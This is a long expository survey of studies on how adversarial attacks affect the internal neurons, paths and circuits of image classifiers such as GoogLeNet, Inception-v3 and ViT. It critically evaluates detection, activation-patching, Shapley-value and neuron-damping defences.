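The datapath studies also looked for a merging point, a layer where the attacked image's datapath joins the datapath of normal images of the target class. In ResNet-101, the attacked panda's datapath moved away from the normal panda's and joined a monkey's. In VGG-16, Liu and colleagues found no obvious merging point with the beagles. The network gave normal beagles a beagle probability of 0.75 to 1 but gave the attacked panda only 0.46, so the panda's internal representation never came to resemble a typical beagle's.

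### Several equally good paths for one image

Two datapaths can differ even when the network processed the images in the same way. Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and extracted two datapaths for the same picture of a deer. The two scored almost equally well by the formula above, but each included a different neuron for deer heads. These neurons did nearly the same job, so the search could select either.

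This randomness makes attacked and normal images look more different than they are. If the search picks one deer-head neuron for the normal image and the other for the attacked image, the datapaths will appear to diverge at that layer even if both neurons respond equally to both images. Hadad and colleagues' toy network poses the same problem for circuits.

To reduce the randomness, Cao and colleagues added a penalty for differences between datapaths. When several neurons would serve equally well, the search now tends to pick one already used for another image in the comparison. This corrects the bias towards finding differences but introduces a bias towards finding overlap. A neuron may appear in many datapaths partly because of the penalty, so shared neurons found this way are weak evidence of a universal component.

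Cao and colleagues then tested how often datapaths show the pattern seen in the panda example. They counted the pattern as present only if the attacked image's datapath moved further from the original's and closer to the target's at each of the last eight layers. On 100 ImageNet classes, they compared each attacked image with the normal target image whose datapath was most similar. The pattern appeared in about 4% of these comparisons, compared with about 1% using an earlier extraction method. A less strict rule would give a higher rate, but the panda and the cannon may still be unusually clear examples.

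### Effective paths

The datapath method grew out of work on critical data routing paths, a method introduced in 2018 that attaches an adjustable gate to each neuron and retrains the gates for every image. The neurons with high gate values form the image's path. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, found that extracting a path took about 106 seconds per image for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and about 406 seconds for ResNet-50. They proposed a faster method that needs no retraining and produces what they call an effective path.

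1. Run the network on an image and start from the output neuron for the predicted label.
2. Multiply each input to that neuron by its weight, which gives the input's contribution to the neuron's value.
3. Keep the fewest inputs whose contributions add up to at least a share θ of that value.
4. Do the same for each neuron that supplied one of those inputs, and continue back to the first layer.

In symbols, for a neuron with value n and inputs nₖ with weights wₖ, the method looks for the smallest set K such that

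Σ nₖwₖ ≥ θ · n, summing over the inputs k in K.

Suppose a neuron has the value 10, the sum of its inputs' contributions of 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and −0.5. With θ = 0.5, the chosen inputs must supply at least 5. The largest contribution alone is not enough, so the method keeps the inputs that supply 4 and 3 and drops the rest. In convolutional layers, it treats each position of a filter as a separate neuron.

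An effective path records only whether each connection is included, so paths from many images are easy to combine. Qiu and colleagues formed a path for each class by combining the paths of all its correctly labelled training images. All the class paths together contained only 13.8% of the connections in LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and 22.2% of those in ResNet-50.

In LeNet, the paths of two classes had an average Jaccard index of about 0.5. If the two paths are the same size, each shares about two-thirds of its connections with the other. The path for the digit 1, which has a distinctive shape, overlapped least with those of other digits, at about 0.35. The paths for 5 and 8 overlapped most, at 0.6. Normal images of different classes therefore use partly different connections, so an attack that changes the label should change the path too, whether or not adversarial images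 have machinery of their own.

For a fairer test, Qiu and colleagues compared each image with the class that the network assigned to it. They calculated what share of the image's path lay inside that class's path:

similarity = (connections in both the image's path and the class's path) / (connections in the image's path).

The similarity was almost always close to 1 for normal digits that the researchers had not used to build the class paths, but mostly below 1 for attacked digits. If an attack made the network classify a 3 as an 8, the network reached that answer partly through connections that real 8s don't rely on. AlexNet showed a similar difference on ImageNet. Various attacks lowered the similarity in nearly the same pattern across its layers, with the largest drop where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers begin.

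Qiu and colleagues also traced paths back from the network's second-ranked label. For that label, attacked images fitted the class path better than normal images did, the reverse of the earlier result. The second-ranked label of an attacked image is often the true one, so much of the ordinary path for the true object evidently survives the attack.

The researchers used these similarities to detect attacks and measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For untargeted attacks, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet and mostly 0.85 to 0.89 on the two ImageNet networks. It fell to 0.82 for the basic iterative method, which closely resembles PGD. In the researchers' comparison, effective paths did better than critical data routing paths on most attacks,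 and much better on attacks left out of the detector's training.

### From an unusual trace to an adversarial circuit

These results don't show that attacked images run through a circuit of their own, because the similarity score measures only how much of an image's path lies inside the class path. It doesn't identify which connections lie outside. Suppose two attacked digits each have a path of 1,000 connections, of which 900 lie inside the class path, so both score 0.9. The remaining 100 connections might be the same for both images, which would be a reason to suspect a shared circuit, or the two sets might not overlap at all. A detector that uses the score would work equally well either way.

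The similar pattern across AlexNet's layers doesn't establish that attacks share a circuit, because two attacks could affect different connections within the same layer. A direct test would check whether the connections outside the class path overlap more between unrelated attacked images than between normal images that the network mislabels.

Images that haven't been attacked can also produce unusual paths. On LeNet, Qiu and colleagues' detector flagged 93.85% of randomly generated images, which contain no digit and no adversarial perturbation. An unusual path may therefore be a sign that an image differs from the training images. Some of the unusual connections in an attacked image's path could also come from the original object. When the method traces the label "8" back through an attacked 3, it may reach neurons that are active because the picture still contains a 3.

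Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, searched directly for paths of neurons, one per layer, that reveal an attack. For each class, the search starts from a random path, swaps one neuron at a time, and keeps a swap if it makes the path better at separating normal images from abnormal ones. Different paths pick up different features even within one class, so the final detector combines the votes of 21 paths.

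This worked much better than effective paths in some networks. Zhao and colleagues set each detector to pass 95% of normal images. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, their method caught 99.5% of PGD attacks, while Qiu and colleagues' method caught 29.1%. But the search selects neurons for what they reveal about an image, so neurons that are excellent for detecting attacks may play no part in causing the error.

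The results also depended on which attacks the researchers used to select the paths. The detector for the same ResNet caught 85.0% of Carlini–Wagner attacks when they selected paths with a mixture of attacks, but only 30.9% when they used Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack alone. In a VGG-16 network, detection fell less, from 94.9% to 83.4%. These drops suggest that the attacks don't all affect the same neurons in the same way.

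Zhao and colleagues' method also detected ordinary pictures from unrelated collections. With paths selected for that purpose, the same ResNet detector caught 91% to 99% of them, depending on the collection. These pictures carry no adversarial perturbation, so activations abnormal enough to detect don't imply an adversarial circuit.

### Could one component flag every attack?

A universal component could serve as a detector only if its activation became abnormal during every attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that one can use a detector robust to perturbations up to size ε to build a classifier robust to perturbations up to size ε/2.

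"Robust" here means that the system accepts the original image x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within ε of x. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce an image z. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. This label is always correct, for the following reasons.

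1. The search always finds something, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it.
2. Any image w that the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x.
3. The detector is robust up to ε, so any image it accepts within that distance of x has the right label. The label of w is therefore correct.

The search would take far too much computation to be practical, so Tramèr calls the resulting classifier inefficient, but the classifier would need no more training data than the detector. The result is useful mainly for checking claims about detection. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. Either these detectors were a major advance that had gone unrecognized, or they were less robust than they appeared.

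The same check applies to a single neuron. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of ordinary images correctly, and one of its neurons flags every successful attack up to ε = 8/255 but no ordinary images. Tramèr's argument then implies that some classifier could label the same 80% correctly under any perturbation up to 4/255. The strongest adversarially trained classifier that Reznik and colleagues used is about as accurate on ordinary images, but it labels only 62.3% correctly under attacks of that size. The theorem doesn't rule out such a neuron, but a claim to have found one needs much stronger evidence than a high detection rate on a fixed set of attacked images.

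That evidence would have to include adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the loss, for example by minimising

L(x', t) + c · D(x'),

where L measures how far the network is from giving the target label t, D is the detector's suspicion score, and c sets the balance between the two aims. PGD then looks for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the monitored activations normal. Detectors have generally done badly against attackers who plan for them. Qiu and colleagues mention MagNet, a detector that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated in 2017 with only slightly larger perturbations. The same two researchers had already bypassed ten other detection methods.

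More recent results show that detectors can fail even against standard attacks, which are designed only to fool the classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested several older detectors against such attacks. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying an image, had an AUC above 0.99 on handwritten digits but only 0.51 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. MagNet scored 0.49 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, so it was often no better than guessing.

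Tramèr's result doesn't apply to a component that carries attacks while its activation stays within the normal range. If every attack towards "bedroom" raised a bed neuron to the level that a real bed produces, the neuron could be essential to all of those attacks, but monitoring its activation wouldn't distinguish them from real bedrooms. Experimenters would have to restore or ablate the neuron to find out what it does.

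## Does restoring one neuron or a small circuit undo an attack?

In GoogLeNet, restoring the most effective single neuron undoes about a fifth of a typical attack, as measured by the patch effect, and restoring a small circuit undoes about a quarter. The most effective neuron usually differs from image to image. These results come from a 2024 paper that Rathi and Yu wrote for a Stanford computer-vision course, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Later work on circuits in image models mostly addresses other questions. For example, *Seeing Through Circuits* finds circuits for particular object classes and for typographic attacks, in which a written word in the picture misleads the classifier.

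### One neuron at a time

Rathi and Yu took 256 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, of which GoogLeNet labelled 74.22% correctly. They attacked each photograph with PGD, targeting a random wrong label, and accuracy fell to zero. Then they restored the clean activation of every convolutional filter, one filter at a time. GoogLeNet has 7,280 filters across 57 convolutional layers, so testing them all on 256 images takes nearly 1.9 million runs. Rathi and Yu say they stopped there because of the computation required.

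On one image, the mean patch effect was 0.002, but a single neuron in layer 53 had an effect of 0.208. The other images showed similar spikes. The table compares these attacks with attacks where Rathi and Yu kept the photograph or the target fixed.

| Attacks | Different neurons that came top | Top neuron's average lead over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 256 images, random targets | 184 | 0.200 |
| One image, 256 targets | 54 | 0.317 |
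| 256 images, one target | 87 | 0.179 |

Rathi and Yu conclude that an attack's effect on each image is localised to one neuron or a small circuit, but that no universal component causes the errors.

### How localised is an effect of 0.2?

Restoring a neuron with a patch effect of 0.2 leaves four-fifths of the damage in place. It corrects the label only if the true label trails the target on the adversarial image by less than a quarter of its lead on the clean image. In the sombrero example, GoogLeNet's confidence in "magnetic compass" rounded to 100.00%, so "sombrero" trailed by at least 9.9 logits. Restoring such a neuron would correct the label only if "sombrero" had led by at least about 40 logits on the clean photograph, which would make it more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as "magnetic compass". That is hard to believe, because GoogLeNet's confidence in "sombrero" was only 90.69% on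 that photograph. Rathi and Yu don't report how often restoring one neuron corrected the label, but it was probably rare.

Comparing the top neuron's effect with the sum of all the effects understates its importance. A mean effect of 0.002 over 7,280 filters adds up to about 15, and 0.208 is only 1.4% of that, but undoing the whole attack counts as 1. The sum is higher because the same signal passes through many layers, and restoring neurons in each of them counts it again. A path from the pixels to GoogLeNet's logits crosses between 12 and 21 convolutional layers. If the network were linear and every path contributed in the same direction, the effects would add up to between 12 and 21 for any attack, however localised.

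The comparison is fairer at the end of the network, where GoogLeNet averages the output of each of its last 1,024 filters over the image and computes every logit as a weighted sum of these averages. Restoring all 1,024 filters would undo the attack completely, and because each logit is a sum, their separate patch effects must add up to exactly 1. A filter with an effect of 0.2 would account for about 200 times an even share, but the other 1,023 together would still account for four-fifths of the attack. The neuron in the example lies one step earlier and acts through 384 of these filters. An attack like this is concentrated in that one neuron matters far more than most, but most of the attack's effect runs through other neurons.

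Rathi and Yu's statistical test adds little. They took the largest patch effect on each image and used a t-test to show that the average of these maxima was above zero (p < 0.001). But the largest of 7,280 numbers will almost certainly be above zero, even if the numbers are pure noise. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the data to select what to test and then running the test on the same data.

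The size of the spike is better evidence that the neuron stands out. Rathi and Yu's margin of error for the example image implies that the patch effects had a standard deviation of about 0.004. If the effects followed a bell curve, the largest of the 7,280 would be about 0.02, but the actual maximum was ten times that.

### Repair or disruption

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that almost any disruption of the network lowers the target's logit, so a neuron could seem important even if it has no particular role in the attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a clean value may not fit with the corrupted activations around it. It recommends control experiments that patch in unrelated activations, and counts evidence for a circuit as strong only if ablating the circuit also destroys the behaviour and the effect carries over to new examples. Rathi and Yu didn't run these checks.

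*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) shows how such controls work, though it studies speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, rather than attacks. Singh and Krishna used a vision transformer that fills in hidden parts of radar scenes, and measured how closely its reconstruction matched the true scene. They used one set of scenes to select 64 of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP. On 72 new scenes, restoring those neurons' clean activations recovered 44.1% of the reconstruction accuracy lost to speckle. In a separate comparison, random sets of 64 neurons recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

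They then replaced the same neurons' activations with clean ones from a different scene, scaled so that the change was equally large. The reconstruction got worse, with a recovery of −20.2%. The original restoration therefore helped because it supplied information about the right scene. The equivalent test in GoogLeNet would be to overwrite the top neuron for the sombrero image with its activation from a clean photograph of, say, a teapot. If "magnetic compass" lost as much of its lead, the original patch effect would come from disrupting the neuron.

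Singh and Krishna also found that the neurons that speckle changed most were not the best ones to restore. Their own method selected neurons by multiplying each neuron's change by how much a small change in that neuron would affect the reconstruction score. Recovery was 44.7% with this method, compared with 29.1% on the same scenes when they picked 64 neurons by size of change alone.

### Why the top neurons are late

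Of the 256 top neurons in Rathi and Yu's main experiment, 254 were in layer 32 or later, and 161 were in the last 15 layers. This is only partly because later layers have more filters. Layers 32 to 57 contain 57% of all filters, so they would have about 146 of the top neurons if those were spread evenly across filters. The last 15 layers contain 35% and would have about 91.

Rathi and Yu infer that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers, which detect edges and curves common to both, and that PGD exploits neurons in later layers. But restoring all 64 filters of the first layer would completely undo any attack, giving a patch effect of 1, because all later layers would be computed from clean values. Low effects for individual first-layer filters therefore show only that the attack is spread across them or still works when any one of them is restored.

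Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the bias towards late components with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation in a run on random words brings back "Prize". The circuit also needs the head, but restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run would reveal both parts.

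Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, found that changing the outputs of a few early filters can greatly reduce accuracy. They tested ResNet-20, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 16 filters in its first layer. For images that the network labelled correctly, they replaced the outputs of some first-layer filters with those from an attacked version of the same image. Replacing one filter's output lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing those of the three most vulnerable filters lowered it by 98 points, but most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. In a larger network that sorts photographs into ten classes, some sets of four filters out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

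The vulnerable filters were largely the same for different attacks. Coppola and Lee compared a stronger version of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump greatly reduced accuracy only when the researchers replaced nearly all the filters, but ranking the sets of filters by their effect on the logits gave nearly the same order for all three attacks. Filters with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they amplify the perturbation more.

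These results don't contradict Rathi and Yu's, since an attack that can take several parallel routes through the early filters would produce both sets of results. Three filters also make up almost a fifth of ResNet-20's first layer. Coppola and Lee don't establish a universal component either. They average over images, so the three worst filters overall may not be the worst on each image. They also count any wrong label as a failure, and a mixture of clean and attacked filters could cause a different error from the one the attack caused.

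### Small circuits

Rathi and Yu used their version of ACDC to test whether neurons that do little alone might undo an attack together, with the same images and targets. For each image they found one sparse circuit, usually of two or three neurons and never more than 11, almost all in the last 20 layers. Restoring the whole circuit had a mean effect of 0.261, about 0.06 more than restoring the best single neuron. The gain may be small because the neurons in a circuit feed into one another, so restoring a late neuron already brings back much of what restoring the earlier ones would add.

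Rathi and Yu's illustration shows a much stronger recovery than this average. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "wooden spoon" with 99.98% confidence, and labelled the attacked version "ox" with 99.94%. Restoring the circuit returned the label to "wooden spoon", with 99.83% confidence. An effect of 0.261 could do this only if "wooden spoon" led "ox" by more than 45 logits on the clean image, so the circuit in this example must have had a far larger effect than most.

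Requiring a patch effect of at least 0.1 also makes small circuits likely. If 1,000 neurons each had an effect of 0.001, restoring all of them might undo the attack, yet none would be included in the circuit. The effects of the last 1,024 filters add up to 1, so no more than ten could reach 0.1 unless others had negative effects. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking instead at how much of the network's performance a circuit recovers as it grows. This would measure localisation in GoogLeNet much better, by showing whether undoing 90% of an attack requires restoring 20 neurons or 2,000.

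Rathi and Yu describe the circuits as unique to each image but don't measure how much they overlap. Different circuits can still do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted different circuits for rare and common words, yet the connections shared by most of them were enough to recover at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest language model. Testing whether this also holds for attacks would require restoring the hat's circuit during an attack on the zebra, which Rathi and Yu didn't try.

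### Rebuilding an image from one activation

In their third experiment, Rathi and Yu changed the image instead of the network. They used PGD to adjust the pixels of each attacked image slightly, bringing the top neuron's activation as close as possible to its value on the clean image. The unmodified GoogLeNet then labelled 21.86% of the adjusted images correctly, up from zero. In one case, it had labelled an attacked image of a zebra "tiger", but labelled the adjusted image "zebra" with 98.08% confidence.

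The procedure seems better at removing the attacker's label than at restoring the original one. Afterward, 7.03% of the images still had the attacker's label, and 22.66% returned to the label they had before the attack, whether or not it was correct. The remaining images, about 70%, received a third label.

Rathi and Yu interpret the result as showing that a single activation is enough to reconstruct an image that receives the correct label. But adjusting the pixels also changes thousands of other activations, and any of these changes might have weakened the attack. They report no comparison with a randomly chosen neuron, or with random noise of the same size. If matching a random neuron to its clean value also restored a fifth of the labels, the experiment would not show that the top neuron is special.

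### Do the same neurons come top more often than chance?

The 184 different top neurons look like strong evidence against sharing, but if attacks shared nothing, the number should be higher. Suppose each of the 256 images picked its top neuron at random from N equally likely filters. The expected number of different neurons would be

N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)²⁵⁶).

With N = 7,280, this gives about 252. Restricting the draw to late layers, in the proportions Rathi and Yu found, lowers it only to about 248. The actual figure is 184, which is what a random draw from about 365 filters, or 5% of the total, would give. Some neurons therefore rank first much more often than expected by chance, and the preference for late layers doesn't explain it.

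The corresponding pool is about 55 filters for one image with many targets, and about 93 for many images with one target. Attacks that share an image or a target are therefore much more likely to have the same top neuron. But Rathi and Yu tested only one image and one target this way, so the difference between 55 and 93 may not hold for others.

Since 184 different neurons came top at least once, no single neuron can have come top on more than 73 of the 256 images (29%), which rules out the simplest kind of universal neuron. Rathi and Yu don't report how often the most frequent neuron came top. One neuron might have come top on 73 images and the other 183 on one each, or many neurons might have come top on two or three each.

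Counting only the top neuron for each image can also hide neurons that many attacks share. A neuron that ranked second on every image would be close to a universal component but would never appear in the count. Small fluctuations could also change which neuron ranks first. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 Small on one sentence-completion task and found that a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Suppose two neurons in GoogLeNet had average effects of 0.15 and 0.14 and varied independently by that much. The neuron with the smaller average would have the larger effect on about 46% of images, even though both contributed to nearly every attack. With dozens of neurons like these, many different ones would rank first.

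A better test would compare the patch effects of all 7,280 neurons between images, with repeated attacks on one photograph as a baseline. Researchers could also choose a fixed set of neurons using some attacks and restore it on others, as Singh and Krishna did for speckle. Their success shows that a fixed set can help across many scenes when the corruption is always the same kind. Attacks towards random labels are more varied, so the same approach might not work for them.

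### Fixed parts in different combinations

Rathi and Yu say the lack of a universal component counts against a central claim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal parts. The claim is that researchers can break a network down completely into components that don't depend on the input.

Finding that restoring different neurons helps most on different images is not evidence against the claim, because a component can do the same thing on every image without being important on every image. A neuron that detects hat brims has the same weights whatever the image, but restoring it will help much more with an attacked image of a sombrero than with one of a zebra. It would be evidence against the claim if the same neuron detected brims in one picture and stripes in another, with no rule to explain the change.

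Even in ordinary classification, channels that are always present in the network can matter mainly for one label. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes ResNet-50 in terms of recurring groups of channels that affect the output together. Switching off the 2% of channels most prominent in the two groups linked to "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Attacks can also have different effects that all follow from the same fixed weights. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attack from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", in a pattern predictable from the last layer's weights.

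The top neuron seems to depend on the combination of photograph and target, as Rathi and Yu also suggest. If each label had its own detector, and restoring the true label's detector always helped most, one photograph attacked towards 256 targets should have had a single top neuron, but it had 54. A detector for the target label can't be the whole explanation either, since attacks towards one target had 87. The 184 different top neurons in the random set would fit with true-label detectors if some labels shared one, because a random set of 256 ImageNet photographs contains about 226 different labels. Rathi and Yu looked for a simple link between the images or labels that shared a top neuron and found none, but they think it likely that some explainable mechanism determines which neurons matter for a given pair, perhaps involving specific visual features of the image.

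## Can switching off the same few neurons stop attacks on many images?

Switching off the same few neurons can stop attacks on many images if the attacker made those images for the original network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, stopped almost every attack on one classifier by switching off the same 16 of its 17,216 filters for every image. But an attacker who recomputes the perturbation for the altered network can still fool it. Later studies have also stopped many attacks by damping or adjusting neurons, but they either didn't test recomputed attacks or found that these attacks removed most of the benefit.

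### Dividing credit among neurons

Switching off neurons one at a time gives misleading results when neurons work together or can compensate for each other's loss. Ghorbani and Zou therefore used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are filters, and the winnings are any score V that an experimenter can measure with some filters on and others off. Ghorbani and Zou switch a filter off by fixing its output at its average over many images.

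A filter's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when the filter joins a subnetwork. If N is the set of all filters, the value of filter i is

φᵢ = (1/|N|) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|),

summing over every set S of filters that leaves out i. C(|N| − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S, so dividing by it gives each size of subnetwork equal weight. One can get the same number by switching on all the filters in a random order, noting how much the score changes when filter i comes on, and averaging over all possible orders.

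Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, and the score is an attack's success rate. The attack succeeds on 100% of images with both neurons on, on 20% with only A on, and on none otherwise. A adds 20 points if it is switched on first and 100 if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 60. B adds nothing if it is switched on first and 80 points if it is switched on second, so its value is 40. The two values add up to 100, the success rate with both neurons on.

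Now suppose the attack always succeeds when both neurons are on and always fails otherwise. Each neuron then has a Shapley value of 50. Each would also have a value of 50 if either neuron alone were enough for the attack to succeed. Switching off just one neuron would lower the success rate by 100 points in the first case and by nothing in the second. The Shapley value therefore counts backup neurons that single ablations miss, but it doesn't show whether an attack could succeed without a given neuron.

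In a large network, the method mostly finds neurons that the attack needs. Inception-v3, the classifier in this study, stops working after losing about a tenth of its filters at random, so removing a filter can matter only while more than nine-tenths of the others are still on. If the filter has a backup, the backup is nearly always still on too. Removing a given filter in a pair would affect the attack in about 9.5% of random orders if the attack needs both filters, but in only about 0.5% if they back each other up.

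A network of 17,216 filters has too many subnetworks to test them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of the filters. Later, they took further samples only for filters they could not yet place inside or outside the top 100. Even so, the calculation for ordinary accuracy took 21 hours on 100 machines.

### Sixteen filters in Inception-v3

To find the filters that attacks rely on, Ghorbani and Zou attacked ImageNet photographs with 30 steps of PGD, using ε = 16/255 and a random target label for each image. They used the score

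V = attack success rate − accuracy on clean images.

The Shapley value for a difference between two scores is the difference between the Shapley values for each score, so a filter's value here is its contribution to attacks minus its contribution to ordinary accuracy. A filter that contributes equally to both has a value near zero, and the filters at the top of the list contribute much more to attacks than to accuracy.

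Switching off the top 16 neurons reduced the attacks' success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou also report that the network then classified a large portion of the attacked images correctly. This is stronger evidence that the attacks were stopped than the drop in success rate, because an attack can fail to produce its target label and still produce a wrong one.

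The altered network also resisted some attacks made on other networks. The success of these attacks fell by 37% on average, though much of it remained. PGD had not fitted these perturbations to Inception-v3, so the 16 filters seem to matter to more than one set of them.

Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are off can still fool the altered network. They don't report how often such an attack succeeds or how large a perturbation it needs, so it's unclear whether switching off the filters makes the network any harder for this attacker to fool.

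### Did the attacks need those filters?

The collapse in the attacks' success has two possible explanations. The attacks may depend on something the 16 filters compute, or PGD may fit each perturbation so closely to one network that many other changes to the network would also make the attack fail.

Attacked images are more sensitive than clean ones to changes in the network. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made 500 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier by inverting the activation of a few randomly chosen neurons. They kept only copies that retained at least 90% of the original accuracy. With 0.7% of the neurons altered, the average clean image changed its label in 7% of the copies, while the average attacked image changed its label in 28% to 56%, depending on the attack. Unattacked images that the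 original network mislabelled changed their label in 40% of the copies on average. The researchers attribute this sensitivity to attacked images lying close to the boundary between two labels, so that a small shift in the boundary puts them on the other side.

Changing the picture can have a similar effect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, moved a small square across CIFAR-10 pictures, covering one part at a time. The classifier's confidence varied much more for attacked pictures than for clean ones.

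This sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole result in Inception-v3. Several of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they stop just past the boundary, but PGD with ε = 16/255 can go well beyond it. Randomly changing 0.7% of the neurons also left around half of the attacked images' labels unchanged, whereas switching off the 16 filters, fewer than 0.1% of the total, removed nearly every target label. This comparison is rough because the networks and attacks were different.

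Another result suggests that the 16 filters aren't the only ones that can be switched off to stop the attacks. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked the filters by neuron conductance, which uses gradients to estimate a neuron's importance. Switching off the top 20 reduced attack success by the same amount, but accuracy on clean images fell to 53.2%. They don't report how many filters the two sets share. If they share few, switching off either of two largely different sets can make attacks on Inception-v3 fail.

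Ordinary classification in this network also depends on very few filters, so a strong dependence on 16 filters is not unique to attacks. Switching off the 20 filters most important to accuracy on clean images lowered that accuracy from 74% to 8%, while switching off 20 random filters made no difference. The attacks seem to rely on a partly different set, since the filters' importance to attacks and their importance to clean accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.3.

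Ghorbani and Zou compare the 16 filters with random ones only for clean accuracy. To separate the two explanations, they would need to switch off sets of random filters that lower clean accuracy by about the same amount, then measure attack success and count how many attacked images return to the true label. It would also help to run PGD on many copies of the network at once, each with different random filters off, so that the perturbation can't depend on the exact details of one copy. If switching off the 16 filters still stops these attacks and switching off random sets doesn't, the attacks depend on those filters.

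In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated which neurons contributed most to an error, then searched for new weights for those neurons instead of switching them off. They used Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack on two networks and tested the repair on attacked images they hadn't used to make it. Attack success fell by 95.0% on a CIFAR-10 network and by 99.8% on a network for German traffic signs, while accuracy fell by less than 1% in each. Adjusting the same number of random neurons in the CIFAR-10 network reduced attack success by only about 0.5%.

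The choice of neurons clearly mattered in that network. But all the attacks on it aimed at the label "airplane", so the repaired neurons may just be part of its ordinary airplane detector. The Inception-v3 results are better evidence that attacks aimed at different labels use the same neurons, because those attacks had random targets. Sun and colleagues also don't report recomputing any attacks against the repaired networks.

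### Damping neurons in a vision transformer

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, tried a similar approach in vision transformers. They first traced how an attack's effects grow through the 12 layers of ViT-Base, numbered 0 to 11. Their main attack, iterative gradient-based optimisation (IGO), adjusts a picture until the network represents it in nearly the same way as a different, chosen picture. They applied it to 500 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

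In layers 0 to 2, the class token for an attacked image was very similar to the one for the clean image. The two gradually diverged in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, their similarity fell sharply, and the attacked image's class token became more like that of the chosen picture. The vectors for individual patches changed in a similar way. The MLPs showed changes earlier than the attention heads.

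Islam and colleagues then looked for the neurons involved. They scored neuron j in layer l by multiplying its activation a by the gradient g, which measures how much a small change in that activation would affect the output, and adding up the products over all patches i:

Iⱼ(l) = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(l) · gᵢⱼ(l).

They call a neuron adversarial if it ranks among the top p% for the attacked image but not for the clean one. With p = 2%, few neurons were adversarial in layers 0 to 2, but the share reached 60–70% in layers 9 to 11 before dropping sharply at the end of the network. They don't state whether this is a share of the important neurons or of the whole layer. Either way, the attack changes which neurons matter to the output far more in late layers than in early ones.

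Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, works as follows.

1. Collect pairs of clean and attacked images for calibration.
2. Find the adversarial neurons for these pairs in each layer, and combine them into one list.
3. Multiply the activation of every neuron on the list by a small number, 0.1 in the main tests, whenever the network runs.

The list of neurons is fixed before testing, so the network damps the same ones for every image. The table gives ViT-Base's accuracy on 200 test images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

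| Images | Without damping | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Single-step attack | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 23.4% | 62.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 15.6% | 72.3% |
| IGO, up to 2,000 steps | 0.0% | 77.8% |

The list, built from Imagenette images, also worked on other classes. When Islam and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 0% to 71.0% under IGO and from 11.7% to 60.0% under 100-step PGD. These figures count only correct labels, so the damping restored the true label. It helped much less in ViT-Small, a smaller model, where accuracy under IGO on Imagenette reached only 25.0%.

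Islam and colleagues do not report recomputing any attack for the damped network, and the pattern in the table suggests that this matters. Damping exactly reversed the ranking of the four attacks, with IGO going from most to least effective and the single-step attack from least to most. An attack that takes more steps can fit its perturbation more closely to the original network, and damping weakened those attacks most, as one would expect if it mainly disturbs finely fitted perturbations.

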